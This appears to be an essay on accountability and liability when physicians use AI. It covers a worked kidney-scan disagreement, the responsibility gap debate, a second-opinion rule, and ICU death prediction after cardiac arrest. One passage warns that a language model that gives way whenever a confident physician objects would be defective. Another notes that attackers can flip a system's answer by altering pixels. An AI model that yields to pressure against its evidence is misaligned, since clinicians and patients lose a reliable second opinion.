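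In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a consultant who was once a physician assistant in neurological intensive care, defends human judgment. Ackerson writes that more than once, the scans and scores showed no change in a patient, but Ackerson sensed that something was wrong and acted, and that the outcome would have been different otherwise. Ackerson concludes that nobody can automate accountability. But the story is about prediction, and without a count of the false alarms it does not show how often that instinct was right. If it does support keeping a human at the bedside, its example is a physician assistant, not a physician.

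The associations have also tried to turn their position into rules. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) describes policies that the AMA's delegates adopted in June. A separate resolution, in AMA (2026), proposed model laws that would bar using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care, and would stop the national federation of state medical boards from opening the way to licenses for AI "providers." ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) is a joint statement that the AMA, the ACP and four other physicians' organizations issued in October. The term "augmented intelligence" refers to AI that assists clinicians and does not replace them.

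Later that month, the AMA called for splitting liability among physicians, developers and health systems, and objected to contract clauses that protect vendors, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). By November, doctors were asking for legal protection from AI errors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026).

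Physicians can ask for legal protection and still insist, without contradiction, that they remain accountable. A surgeon who pays no damages may still have to face the family and a licensing board, and it may well be unfair to blame a physician for a flaw in someone else's software. But that protection would weaken the argument that physicians make better decisions because they have something to lose, since they would have less to lose. The case for keeping them in charge would then depend more on their professional conscience and on what patients are owed.

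## Who is responsible when a physician and a machine disagree

Liability is hardest to settle when the physician and the AI system disagree. Few people would call a physician careless for reaching a wrong answer that the system also gave. But when the two answers differ, the physician has to reject one, and the rejected answer may turn out to be right.

Suppose a scan shows a growth in the middle of a patient's kidney. The physician in charge reads it as benign, and an AI system reads it as cancer. On earlier scans with known answers, the system was right 95 percent of the time and the physician 85 percent. *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) uses these figures for a conflict of this kind. A biopsy would be too dangerous, and a surgeon can remove the growth only by removing the whole kidney, which is irreversible.

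A system's overall accuracy can overstate how much a physician should trust it when they disagree. Suppose the system is right on 95 percent of scans and the physician on 85 percent, that each is equally accurate on cancers and benign growths, and that their errors are independent. On 2,000 scans, half of them showing cancer, they will disagree on 370. The system will be right on 285 of those, or 77 percent, and the physician on the other 85.

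The share of growths that are cancer also matters. If it were only one in ten, the system would be right in 27 percent of the disagreements in which it said cancer and the physician said benign, because many more benign growths could trigger false alarms. It would still be more accurate than the physician overall. When half the growths are cancer, the physician should put the chance of cancer in such a disagreement at 77 percent and defer to the system if the patient's treatment threshold is lower than that. If the physician defers, nearly one in four of these patients will lose a healthy kidney.

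### The four outcomes

The physician can defer to the system or overrule it, and either choice can turn out right or wrong. The last column of the table describes England, where the law makes the physician the easiest person to sue.

| Choice and result | Who deserves blame | Who can give reasons | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers, and the growth was cancer | Nobody | The physician, but only from the system's record | Nobody |
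| Defers, and the kidney was healthy | Disputed | The physician, but only from the system's record | The hospital, through a claim against the physician |
| Overrules, and the growth is benign | Nobody | The physician, from the scan | Nobody |
| Overrules, and the growth is cancer | The physician, if the reasons were poor | The physician, from the scan | The hospital, through a claim against the physician |

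Physicians learn more about the outcome when they defer to the system than when they overrule it. If a physician defers and the kidney is removed, a pathologist examines it, and the physician soon finds out whether the system was right. A physician who overrules the system finds out for certain only if a cancer grows. If the growth is benign, it stays in place, and the physician may never learn that overruling was correct. Overruling therefore tends to look worse in a physician's record than it is.

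In *When Medical AI Works Well*, the philosopher de Melo-Martín (2026) describes a similar imbalance in blame. If a patient does badly after a physician follows the AI, the physician, the hospital and the vendor can share the responsibility, but if the physician rejected the AI's advice, the decision may look reckless. A physician may also have to justify disagreeing with the AI, but not agreeing with it. In the kidney case, this imbalance pushes the physician toward operating at a lower probability of cancer than the patient's values call for, as fear of a lawsuit can.

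### The responsibility gap

The disputed case in the table is the one in which a surgeon removed a healthy kidney because the physician trusted the system. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that in such cases there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. People are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts and have control, meaning that they can choose freely among alternatives based on those facts. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through an operating manual that explains what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, so neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.

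One of Matthias's examples is a system for detecting lung cancer in biopsy samples. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. A false alarm can cause a patient great distress and expense, but the programmer did the best anyone could, and the system's limits were known beforehand. Matthias dismisses the obvious remedy of having an expert check each result because the system was meant for places that have no expert.

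The kidney case has an expert, so that reason for dismissing the remedy does not apply. Many medical systems also fit the description poorly, because their developers turn off learning before selling them. Part of the problem remains, though, because the physician knows how often the system is right but not why it called this growth cancer, and the developer could not have predicted its answer on this scan.

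Before writing about medicine with Hatherley, Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers whether to blame the designers, the commanding officer or the machine. Sparrow argues that the designers are not responsible for the aircraft's choices, because they built it to choose for itself, and that nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. That leaves the officer, but Sparrow says that blaming the officer would sometimes mean blaming someone for actions they did not control (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

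Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because respect for an enemy requires at least that somebody can accept responsibility for killing them, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why the killing happened. This is a much stronger form of the claim that patients are owed an answer. If it applied to medicine, it would be wrong for a hospital to use a system when nobody could answer for its harms, however many lives it saved.

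However, a physician has more control than Sparrow's officer, who sends the aircraft out and cannot call back the bomb. The physician sees the system's answer before anyone operates on the kidney. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval would solve the problem for a while, but expects the speed of battle to eventually force humans out of the decision. Kidney surgery is rarely that urgent, so the pressure on a hospital to drop human approval is more likely to come from cost and the number of scans.

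### Whether the gap is real

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* and Sebastian Köhler and colleagues. On this view, a person can be responsible for choosing to rely on an opaque tool. A physician who uses a system knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes nobody can foresee has taken a known risk. The physician is to blame for any resulting harm if taking that risk was careless. If it was reasonable, the harm was an accident, as can also happen without such tools.

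This handles the kidney case fairly well. Suppose the physician told the patient about the disagreement, explained that the system is right in about 77 percent of such cases, and learned that the patient would much rather lose a kidney than miss a cancer. The physician is then responsible for a reasonable gamble that went badly, but doesn't deserve blame. If instead the physician never asked whether anyone had tested the system on scans like this one, and it turns out to be unreliable on them, the physician, or whoever at the hospital should have checked, deserves blame.

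Matthias could correctly reply that nobody in the first version controlled the system's mistake. But harms that are nobody's fault, which surgery produced long before AI did, do not show that the practice of holding people responsible has gone wrong. In an example Matthias gives, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

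The patient who has lost a healthy kidney will still want an explanation. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams to show how someone can owe an explanation without deserving blame. A lorry driver who has broken no rule hits and kills a child because he could not have stopped in time. Most people think that the driver should still apologize and explain what happened. Giubilini sets out a solution from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, who holds that people must answer for an outcome if they helped to cause it and had a duty to prevent it. If a surgeon removes a healthy kidney after a physician defers to the system, the physician meets both conditions and must answer for the operation, even if nobody is to blame for the system's mistake.

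The argument that there is no responsibility gap is less convincing when physicians have little choice about whether to rely on the system. A hospital may tell them to follow it, or give them two minutes for each scan. The hospital is then responsible, because it decided to work that way. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does, which they call a "blank check." Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, responds to Sparrow by spreading responsibility along the military chain of command.

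A hospital's medical director could sign for the system, or the hospital could divide responsibility among the people who bought the system, tested it and set the rules for its use. Either arrangement would give the patient someone to hold accountable for the consequences, but would do much less to provide someone who can explain the decision. A director who signed a year ago, for example, cannot explain why this patient's kidney had to come out.

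### Success rates and reasons

A physician who defers to the machine has few reasons to give for the decision. Herrmann and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. Seeing rain fall is first-order evidence that it is raining. Hearing it from a friend is higher-order evidence, because it suggests that the friend has evidence. The physician has first-order evidence about the kidney, such as the shape of the growth and the findings from examining the patient. An opaque system gives only a verdict, supported by the system's success rate.

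Two doctors who disagree can show each other what they saw. Herrmann and colleagues, building on earlier work by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, compare an opaque system to a colleague who announces a diagnosis and refuses to discuss it. They add that the physician often knows when the 85 percent figure is misleading, having seen whether this is a textbook case, whether the scanner is new and who slept badly. The physician has no such knowledge about the system, whose mistakes can be bizarre. One image classifier labeled a dragonfly a manhole cover with 99 percent probability.

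Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the physician cannot rationally resolve the conflict. This goes too far, because being unable to refine an estimate is not a reason to ignore it. For a physician who knows only the two success rates, the best estimate is still that the system has a 77 percent chance of being right. But they are right that additional knowledge can change the answer. If the physician is right on 97 percent of textbook cases and this is one of them, the system's chance of being right in a disagreement falls to 37 percent, assuming that textbook cases are no easier for the system. The physician should then probably overrule it, though Meehl would have asked to see the record behind the 97 percent.

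Another reply is that doctors do not need to know a machine's reasons. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already accepts treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without agreeing on how it steadies mood. Theories about how a treatment works have also often been wrong, and doctors who trusted them have sometimes harmed patients. London therefore prefers an accurate system that nobody can explain to a less accurate one that doctors can follow.

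The main objection, from Grote and Berens, is that the physician would be accountable for a diagnosis without having the means to evaluate it. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, add that this differs from ordinary medical ignorance. Doctors' knowledge of a drug may be incomplete or uncertain, but they have some knowledge and can share it with the patient. With an opaque system, neither doctor nor patient gets a useful account of how the system got from the scan to its answer.

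London's argument that relying on the system can be justified is the more convincing one. A success rate measured on thousands of scans is the same kind of evidence as a drug trial, and doctors are right to act on drug trials. But a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can watch the patient, measure the level of lithium in the blood and stop the drug. After the kidney operation, the doctor has nothing left to adjust, so the doctor's ignorance can do more damage.

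The objection also does not show that nobody can answer for the operation. As in the pancreas case, a physician who had asked about the patient's values could explain why operating was reasonable, even without knowing why the system classified the growth as cancer.

### The case for keeping a physician in control

Verdicchio and Perin oppose fully automated medicine, but they accept only two of the four arguments they consider against it. They are unconvinced by the objection that systems learn from data supplied by people, who make mistakes, because some systems are already more accurate than trained professionals. They also put little weight on the claim that medicine is an art requiring human creativity. The two arguments they accept are that an attacker can reverse a system's answer by changing a few pixels that no human would notice, and that patients have a right to an explanation.

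The security argument supports having some check on the system, but the check need not be a physician. A doctor looking at the altered image would not see the change, though one who had read the scan independently might notice that the system's answer was odd. The problem with the argument from explanation, as already described, is that a physician can explain a decision without being able to explain the system's reading.

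Verdicchio and Perin's proposal for dividing responsibility is more useful. In a surgical team, each member may assume that the others are doing their jobs properly unless there are clear signs otherwise. They call this the principle of confidence and would extend it to AI. A physician who relied on the system would normally be free of blame, but would lose this protection by using it for something regulators had not approved, or by trusting it despite "concrete and serious doubts" about its reliability.

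Verdicchio and Perin apply the principle to a system that misses a cancer. The kidney case is harder because the physician has seen the scan and thinks the growth is benign. If that opinion counts as a serious doubt, the principle protects only physicians who had no contrary opinion. If it does not count, physicians may approve the removal of an organ they believe is healthy and deserve no blame. Verdicchio and Perin say that the physician sometimes has a duty to contradict the system, but their examples do not settle whether a difference of opinion alone is enough to create that duty.

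### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, offer a procedure for exactly this situation. It works as follows:

1. The physician in charge examines the evidence and reaches a diagnosis before consulting the system.
2. The system produces its own diagnosis from the same evidence.
3. If the two match, the physician can go ahead without asking anyone else.
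4. If the system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's, the physician must get a second opinion from another physician.
5. The two physicians discuss their reasons, and the physician in charge settles on a diagnosis and answers for it.

The rule depends on what a second opinion is for. When two equally qualified doctors disagree, each has reason to be less confident, and they can resolve the matter by exchanging reasons. Kempt and Nagel argue that a physician cannot do this with a machine. The physician cannot confirm the machine's answer or correct it through argument, but cannot ignore it either, so the whole burden of proof falls on the physician. Kempt and Nagel think tools that highlight which parts of an image affected the result do not solve this problem, because physicians read their own assumptions into the highlighted parts.

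They compare the machine to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the physician should not be allowed to adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But a sensible physician would take the diagnosis very seriously, especially if the colleague had been right in 77 percent of earlier disagreements, and the physician could bear the responsibility for adopting it. The example does show why a physician would want to ask someone who is still alive.

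Language models have weakened part of this argument. Unlike the image classifiers that Kempt and Nagel mainly had in mind, they can give reasons, respond to objections and change their answers. It is not clear that this makes them better at giving second opinions. Kempt and Nagel warn that if physicians could adjust a system's settings, they might keep adjusting them until it agreed. A system that changes its answer whenever a confident physician objects would have the same defect.

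The rule improves accountability. If the second physician agrees with the machine that the growth is cancer, the patient loses the kidney because a physician examined the scan and found reasons to operate. If the second physician agrees that the growth is benign, two people can explain why they overruled the machine. Either way, no physician has to approve an irreversible operation solely because of the machine's success rate. The rule also interrupts the physician at the moment they disagree with the machine, as the most effective prompts in Liu and Wu's experiment did.

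### What the rule costs

On the 2,000 kidney scans, the physician and the system agree on 1,630, so the rule requires a second physician in fewer than one case in five. Both are wrong on 15 of the scans they agree on, and nobody reviews those again.

Always deferring to the machine would give the right answer in 285 of the 370 disagreements. Suppose instead that a second physician, also right 85 percent of the time, settles each one. If the two physicians' mistakes are unrelated, the second will get about 315 right. Letting the second physician decide then does better than deferring to the machine, even though the machine is more accurate than either physician.

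However, physicians learn from the same textbooks and find the same scans difficult, so their mistakes are probably related. Suppose the second physician is still right 85 percent of the time overall, but only half the time on scans the first one misread. The rule would then give the right answer in 220 of the 370 disagreements, 65 fewer than deferring to the machine would. About half of those 65 patients would keep a cancer, and the rest would lose a healthy kidney. To match the machine, the second physician would have to be right on about 74 percent of the scans the first physician misread.

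Hospitals can measure that percentage, and the case for the rule depends heavily on it. A hospital that finds it is 50 percent and keeps the rule has decided that having a human who can give reasons is worth 65 wrong answers in every 2,000 scans. It might defend that decision, but it should tell patients about it. It could also try to raise the percentage by choosing a second physician who has different training and reads the scan without knowing the first physician's opinion.

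Kempt and Nagel also acknowledge that, because the physician must reach a diagnosis first, the system saves the physician no time and does not help places short of doctors. They make an exception where no doctor is available, since a machine's diagnosis is then better than none. They are less clear about how large a difference counts as a disagreement. "Benign" and "cancer" plainly conflict, but it is harder to say whether a physician's estimate of 40 percent and a system's estimate of 60 percent do. One sensible test would be whether the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the patient's treatment threshold.

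### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

In practice, blame may not go to whoever had control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the human closest to a failing automated system a "moral crumple zone." Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, that person may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

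Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about medicine in England in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They fear that clinicians will draw liability away from AI systems as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. Lawton, who runs a hospital trust's clinical AI, declared being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest. Health service guidance says that a professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it, but the professional may know little about the system's training data or how it reached its answer.

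The law gives patients reasons to sue the physician rather than the developer. A patient who has lost a healthy kidney can bring an ordinary negligence claim against the physician, which requires less evidence than a claim against the developer. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, so somebody can pay. To win against the developer, the patient would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque system. When Lawton and colleagues wrote, English product liability law dated from 1987 and did not appear to cover software supplied without hardware. A physician who loses can ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but faces the same difficulties, and the developer may have ruled out such claims by contract. A patient's position is simpler if the manufacturer has agreed to accept liability.

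The hospital pays damages only if the physician was at fault, and *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* points out that a lawsuit can harm a physician personally and professionally even when someone else pays. It adds that developers who are never liable for wrong answers have little reason to make a system better than it needs to be to sell. One common proposal is to divide liability by how independently the system works. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a 2025 review, says the law would be simpler if developers were liable for autonomous tools and clinicians for those that only assist, but it considers the best approach to be strict liability, which does not depend on fault, shared among more parties. Verdicchio and Perin reject dividing liability by level of automation as too simple, because the scanner's manufacturer, the programmers and the hospitals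 that supplied the data may all have contributed to the mistake.

"Blame without control" fits some of the kidney outcomes better than others. A physician who overrules the system and misses a cancer had control, and is in the same position as any doctor who misreads a scan. A physician who defers to the system still decides whether the operation happens, but cannot control whether the system is right. Even a physician who always made the choice more likely to be right would be wrong in 85 of the 370 disagreements, through no fault of their own.

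When someone suffers serious harm, people look for a wrongdoer to punish, but a machine is not a suitable one and the humans around it may not deserve punishment. Danaher (2016) called this problem the "retribution gap." The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the same worry as an objection to military robots. The danger for the physician is that people will want to punish whoever was in the room. Requiring a named human to answer for each decision makes that more likely, and people who defend premise 4 should count this as a drawback.

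Lawton and colleagues would reduce the problem by having the system predict what is likely to happen with each option instead of recommending an operation. The physician and patient would then decide together. The physician would be responsible for a choice that he or she understood, and the developer would be responsible for the accuracy of the predictions. Premises 1 and 2 suggest the same division of work. The physician and the system could still disagree about the chance of cancer, but the physician would no longer have to accept or reject a decision that the machine seemed to have already made.

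### What patients and physicians say

For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues surveyed 51 patients with localized prostate cancer at a Belgian university hospital and interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. About 71 percent of those surveyed agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45 percent wanted it used in their own care, and another 45 percent were unsure. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, nearly half were highly concerned about accountability and errors, and slightly more were highly concerned about losing human contact.

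In the interviews, patients consistently wanted a physician to be responsible. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. They were also more willing to accept a physician's mistake than an AI's. Koshmanova and colleagues think this was because a physician is an identifiable person who can explain a decision, not necessarily because patients considered physicians more accurate.

This is some evidence that patients want what premise 4 says they are owed, but weak evidence about how much they would give up for it. The study was small, took place at one hospital, and had participants discuss a future tool that would work alongside physicians and help decide who needed a biopsy. Koshmanova and colleagues also say that their questions may have encouraged people to focus on the physician. Nobody asked the patients how many extra mistakes they would accept to keep a physician in charge.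 If the kidney physician always overruled the system, wrong answers in the 370 disagreements would rise from 85 to 285. Some patients might still prefer that, but most would probably want to know the numbers first.

The Belgian physicians agreed that they were ultimately responsible, and some resented it. One radiologist would have preferred the developers to take responsibility, and said the software was "not worth the money" if physicians still had to supervise everything and answer for it. Another complained that the software always gives an answer and never indicates uncertainty. Patients hoped that AI would help most in complex cases, where the physicians trusted it least.

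In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a 2025 interview study, three of 20 participants worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation, while two thought AI could help them document and defend their decisions. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, another 2025 study, disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for the AI's mistakes. One psychiatrist expected that the doctor would still be at fault if a patient died by suicide after the doctor had trusted the AI.

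Patients in the Belgian study disagreed about whether they needed to know that a physician had used AI. One compared AI to a plumber's tools, which are the plumber's business. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Some physicians feared that mentioning AI would only confuse or frighten people, particularly when its answer conflicted with the physician's.

The comparison with a plumber is reasonable when the physician and the system agree. When they disagree about removing a kidney, the patient needs to know, because the disagreement is part of the risk. A physician who keeps quiet about it, even out of kindness, has decided alone whether the patient should risk losing a healthy kidney or leaving a cancer untreated.

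## Predicting death and withdrawing life support

If doctors turn off a ventilator because they wrongly expect the patient never to wake up, the patient dies and nobody finds the mistake, whereas a pathologist finds within days that a surgeon has removed a healthy kidney because of a wrong diagnosis. Ng Kwan Hoong's letter in The Star used the decision to withdraw life support as its example. It is the hardest test of premise 5, the claim that the demand for an accountable human becomes stricter when a decision is irreversible. Supporting this decision is also one of the oldest uses of computer prediction in medicine.

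### The Riyadh program and the APACHE scores

In the 1980s, intensive care units began using a score called APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) to measure how ill their patients were. APACHE II, the 1985 version, adds up points for age, chronic illness and 12 routine measurements, such as temperature and heart rate. *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine* explains that scores like this estimate a patient's chance of survival from what happened to similar patients, without explaining why the patient is likely to live or die. Hospitals have often used the scores on groups of patients. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* describes how a hospital can compare its number of deaths with the number that a later version, APACHE IV, predicts for equally ill patients.

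Chang, a surgeon at the Riyadh Armed Forces Hospital in Saudi Arabia, wanted to predict outcomes for individual patients. A score from the day of admission does not show whether treatment is working, so Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988), in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis*, scored 310 patients every day and adjusted the scores for how many organs had failed and for how long. The Riyadh Intensive Care Program, which came out of this work, predicted death from the level of the score and how much it had changed since the day before.

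*Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989) compared the program's predictions with those of two clinicians and the unit's nurses, who judged every day whether each patient would die or had an unknown outcome. The comparison treated withdrawing therapy as a prediction task, at which the program could outperform doctors.

*Outcome Prediction for the Individual Patient in the ICU* reports an early test of a program that predicted death, using 831 patients whose doctors did not see the predictions. The program correctly predicted 109 of the 290 deaths, 40 percent of them within 48 hours, and none of the patients it predicted would die survived. Based on these results, a hospital could have stopped treatment early for more than a third of its dying patients without losing anyone who would have lived. However, a program with a true error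 rate of about 3 percent could still have made 109 correct predictions in a row.

The program's perfect record ended with *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis* (1992), for which doctors at a teaching hospital ran it on data from 1,155 patients. It correctly predicted about 31 of the 209 deaths, but also predicted the deaths of three patients who survived. Its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it did not predict death, was above 99 percent. But a doctor about to act on a prediction of death needs to know how often such predictions are wrong, and here 3 in 34 were, or about 9 percent. The doctors were unwilling to recommend the program for general use.

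They suspected that a change in the hospital's antibiotic policy had caused the three errors. If so, the program had correctly predicted deaths under the old treatment, but the new treatment could save some similar patients. A hospital that had been withdrawing support based on the program's predictions would never have learned this, because those patients would have died as predicted.

### The SUPPORT trial

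Both sides in the dispute assumed that doctors would act on a good prediction. A large American trial, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT), tested this assumption at five teaching hospitals, with results published in 1995. The patients had conditions such as coma, advanced cancer or multiple organ failure, and about half died within six months. According to Relias Media's *Hippocrates in the ICU*, 38 percent of those who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care, and 46 percent had been on a ventilator within three days of death.

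The controlled phase of the trial included about 4,800 patients. In the intervention group, doctors received computer estimates of each patient's chances of survival and of severe disability. A specially trained nurse also talked with patients, families and staff about the prognosis and the patient's wishes. The intervention made no measurable difference to care. Do-not-resuscitate orders came no earlier, doctors were no better at knowing whether their patients wanted resuscitation, patients spent just as long in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator before they died, and reported pain did not fall.

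SUPPORT suggests that better predictions do not necessarily improve care by themselves, since a physician with full authority over the decision can ignore them. It also casts doubt on the idea that human conversation makes the difference, because the intervention included a nurse whose job was to have those conversations. The result is more than 30 years old, and a printed estimate is easier to ignore than a system that can answer questions. Still, the doctors in the trial showed little sign of automation bias and carried on much as before.

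### Which signs doctors use after cardiac arrest

Predictions have much more influence after cardiac arrest. When the heart stops, the brain goes without oxygen, and many patients whose hearts start again remain in a coma. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that over 150,000 Americans enter hospital after resuscitation each year, and that around 70 percent of them die there. Most deaths from the resulting brain injury follow a decision to withdraw life support because doctors expect a poor recovery, according to *Part 11*, the American Heart Association's 2025 guideline on care after cardiac arrest.

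The European guidelines of 2025, in the version that Resuscitation Council UK publishes, list six signs of a poor outcome.

| Test | Sign of a poor outcome | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | Neither pupil reacts to light and neither eye blinks at a touch | 72 hours or later |
| Evoked potentials | Stimulating a nerve in either arm produces no response in the brain's cortex | 24 hours or later |
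| EEG (brain waves) | Almost no activity, or bursts separated by near silence | After 24 hours |
| Blood test for NSE, a protein from damaged nerve cells | More than 60 micrograms per liter | At 48 or 72 hours |
| Observation of movement | Continuous jerking of the whole body | Within 72 hours |
| CT or MRI scan | Widespread damage from lack of oxygen | Read together with the other tests |

A poor outcome is likely if the patient is still unconscious at 72 hours or later, shows at least two of these signs, and has no sedatives or other problems that could be distorting the test results. Doctors may record most of the signs earlier, but should draw no conclusion before 72 hours. The American guideline has doctors wait longer, until 72 hours after the patient's temperature is normal and sedation has stopped. For cooled patients, that usually means at least five days after the heart restarted.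 If the tests conflict, the guideline allows doctors to keep observing and testing.

*Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, the 2026 plan for a new study, cites an analysis of more than 4,000 patients in which one type of test alone was unreliable, but any two together accurately identified the patients who would do badly.

The European guidelines also tell doctors to discuss the prognosis and the withdrawal of support separately, because withdrawal should depend on the patient's age, other illnesses and preferences as well as on the brain injury. This rule puts premise 1 into practice. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, a trial protocol, separates the two tasks completely by having an outside physician make the prognosis and not allowing that physician to recommend withdrawal. A machine could take over that physician's role without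 changing who decides whether to withdraw support.

In practice, doctors often don't wait. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) reports that at a Pittsburgh hospital, the median time from arrest to withdrawal of life support for an expected poor neurological outcome was 76 hours, and a quarter of these withdrawals came within 37 hours. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that doctors at another hospital limited treatment early in about a third of patients whose prognosis was still indeterminate.

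### How withdrawal makes a prediction come true

Suppose a test predicts that 100 patients will die. Doctors withdraw support from 90 of them, and all 90 die. Of the ten whose treatment continues, eight die. The hospital records 98 deaths, so the test appears to be 98 percent accurate. But if 80 percent of such patients die when treatment continues, 18 of the 90 would have lived had theirs continued.

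In general, let w be the share of patients from whom doctors withdraw support and t the share who would die with continued treatment. The test will appear to be right in a share of cases equal to

w + (1 − w)t

With w = 0.9 and t = 0.8, this is 0.98. With w = 1, it is 1 whatever t is, so if doctors always acted on the test, its record would be perfect even if they had picked the patients at random. Estimating t from the ten patients who kept their treatment would be unreliable, because they are unlikely to resemble the other 90. Doctors may have continued treatment because those patients looked slightly better or because their families insisted.

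The records can also make the better of two predictors look worse. The Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. In the example, a system that gave each of the 100 patients an 80 percent chance of dying would exactly match the death rate under continued treatment. On the hospital's records it would score 0.052, while a system that gave each patient a 98 percent chance would score 0.020 and look much better. If every patient had kept their treatment, the first system would have scored 0.160 and the second 0.192.

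Real studies come close to these proportions. *The semi-quantitative cardiac arrest brain ischemia (CABI) score for magnetic resonance imaging* (2025) tested a way of scoring brain scans on 90 patients, and doctors had withdrawn life support from 63 of them. In *Serum neuron-specific enolase as predictor of outcome in comatose cardiac-arrest survivors* (2011), 93 percent of deaths followed a decision to withdraw treatment.

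Doctors learn from the same distorted record. As Elmer and colleagues point out, clinicians develop expertise by finding out whether their judgments were right, but after they withdraw life support, the patient's death seems to confirm the poor prognosis. Twenty years in intensive care could therefore make a doctor more confident but no more accurate.

### How many patients might have lived

Researchers have tried to estimate the number of lost survivors in two main ways, with very different results. A 2016 multicenter study, cited by NEJM Clinician, estimated that if doctors had not withdrawn support early, 26 percent of all the patients could have survived, and 16 percent of all the patients could have survived neurologically intact. The researchers matched 916 patients who lost support within about three days with similar patients who did not, and looked at how the second group did. By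 extrapolation, early withdrawal might account for about 2,300 deaths a year in the United States, including nearly 1,500 people who could have recovered good function.

The matching accounted for age, medical history and the circumstances of the arrest, but not for brain scans, EEGs or the doctors' examinations. The patients who stayed on life support may therefore have had milder brain injuries, in which case the estimate is too high.

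Elmer and colleagues asked a panel of 38 experts about 1,431 patients who had died and whose potential to recover was uncertain. Of these patients, 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, and doctors might have held back some of their treatments. Several experts estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put the chance at 1 percent or more in 63.8 percent of cases, and all the experts reviewing the case did so in 15.9 percent.

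The 63.8 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because if each of the 913 patients it covers had exactly a 1 percent chance of survival, about nine would have survived. In 85.8 percent of cases, every expert thought the chance was below 10 percent. These estimates are much lower than the 16 percent from matching, but the experts knew that the patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life support was common. They were good at recognizing clear recoveries. When they assessed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome, they never put the chance below 25 percent, but how well they judged doubtful cases is unknown.

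The experts' disagreement matters as much as their average. In 48 percent of cases, some put the chance below 1 percent and others at 1 percent or above. A family usually hears from one team, so whether it hears "no chance" or "a very small chance" may depend on who is working that week.

### Patients whose treatment continued

Better evidence comes from patients who keep their life support. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. It excluded patients if doctors had withdrawn their life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 had recovered well. The table gives the number of those 33 who had earlier shown a sign that is supposed to predict a poor outcome.

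| Sign | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reflexes | 5 of 29 (17.2%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) |
| Worst EEG patterns | 2 of 19 (10.5%) | 0 of 20 |
| No response to nerve stimulation | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| Very high NSE | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

The two-sign rule did well. One of the 15 patients with two or more signs in the first week recovered, and none of the 16 with two or more by the end of the second week did. Goetze and colleagues cite a Korean registry and an Italian study that found no false alarms for any recommended pair of signs in settings where doctors rarely or never withdrew support. In *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* (2026), Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues conclude from such studies that self-fulfilling predictions may not fully explain the tests' apparent accuracy.

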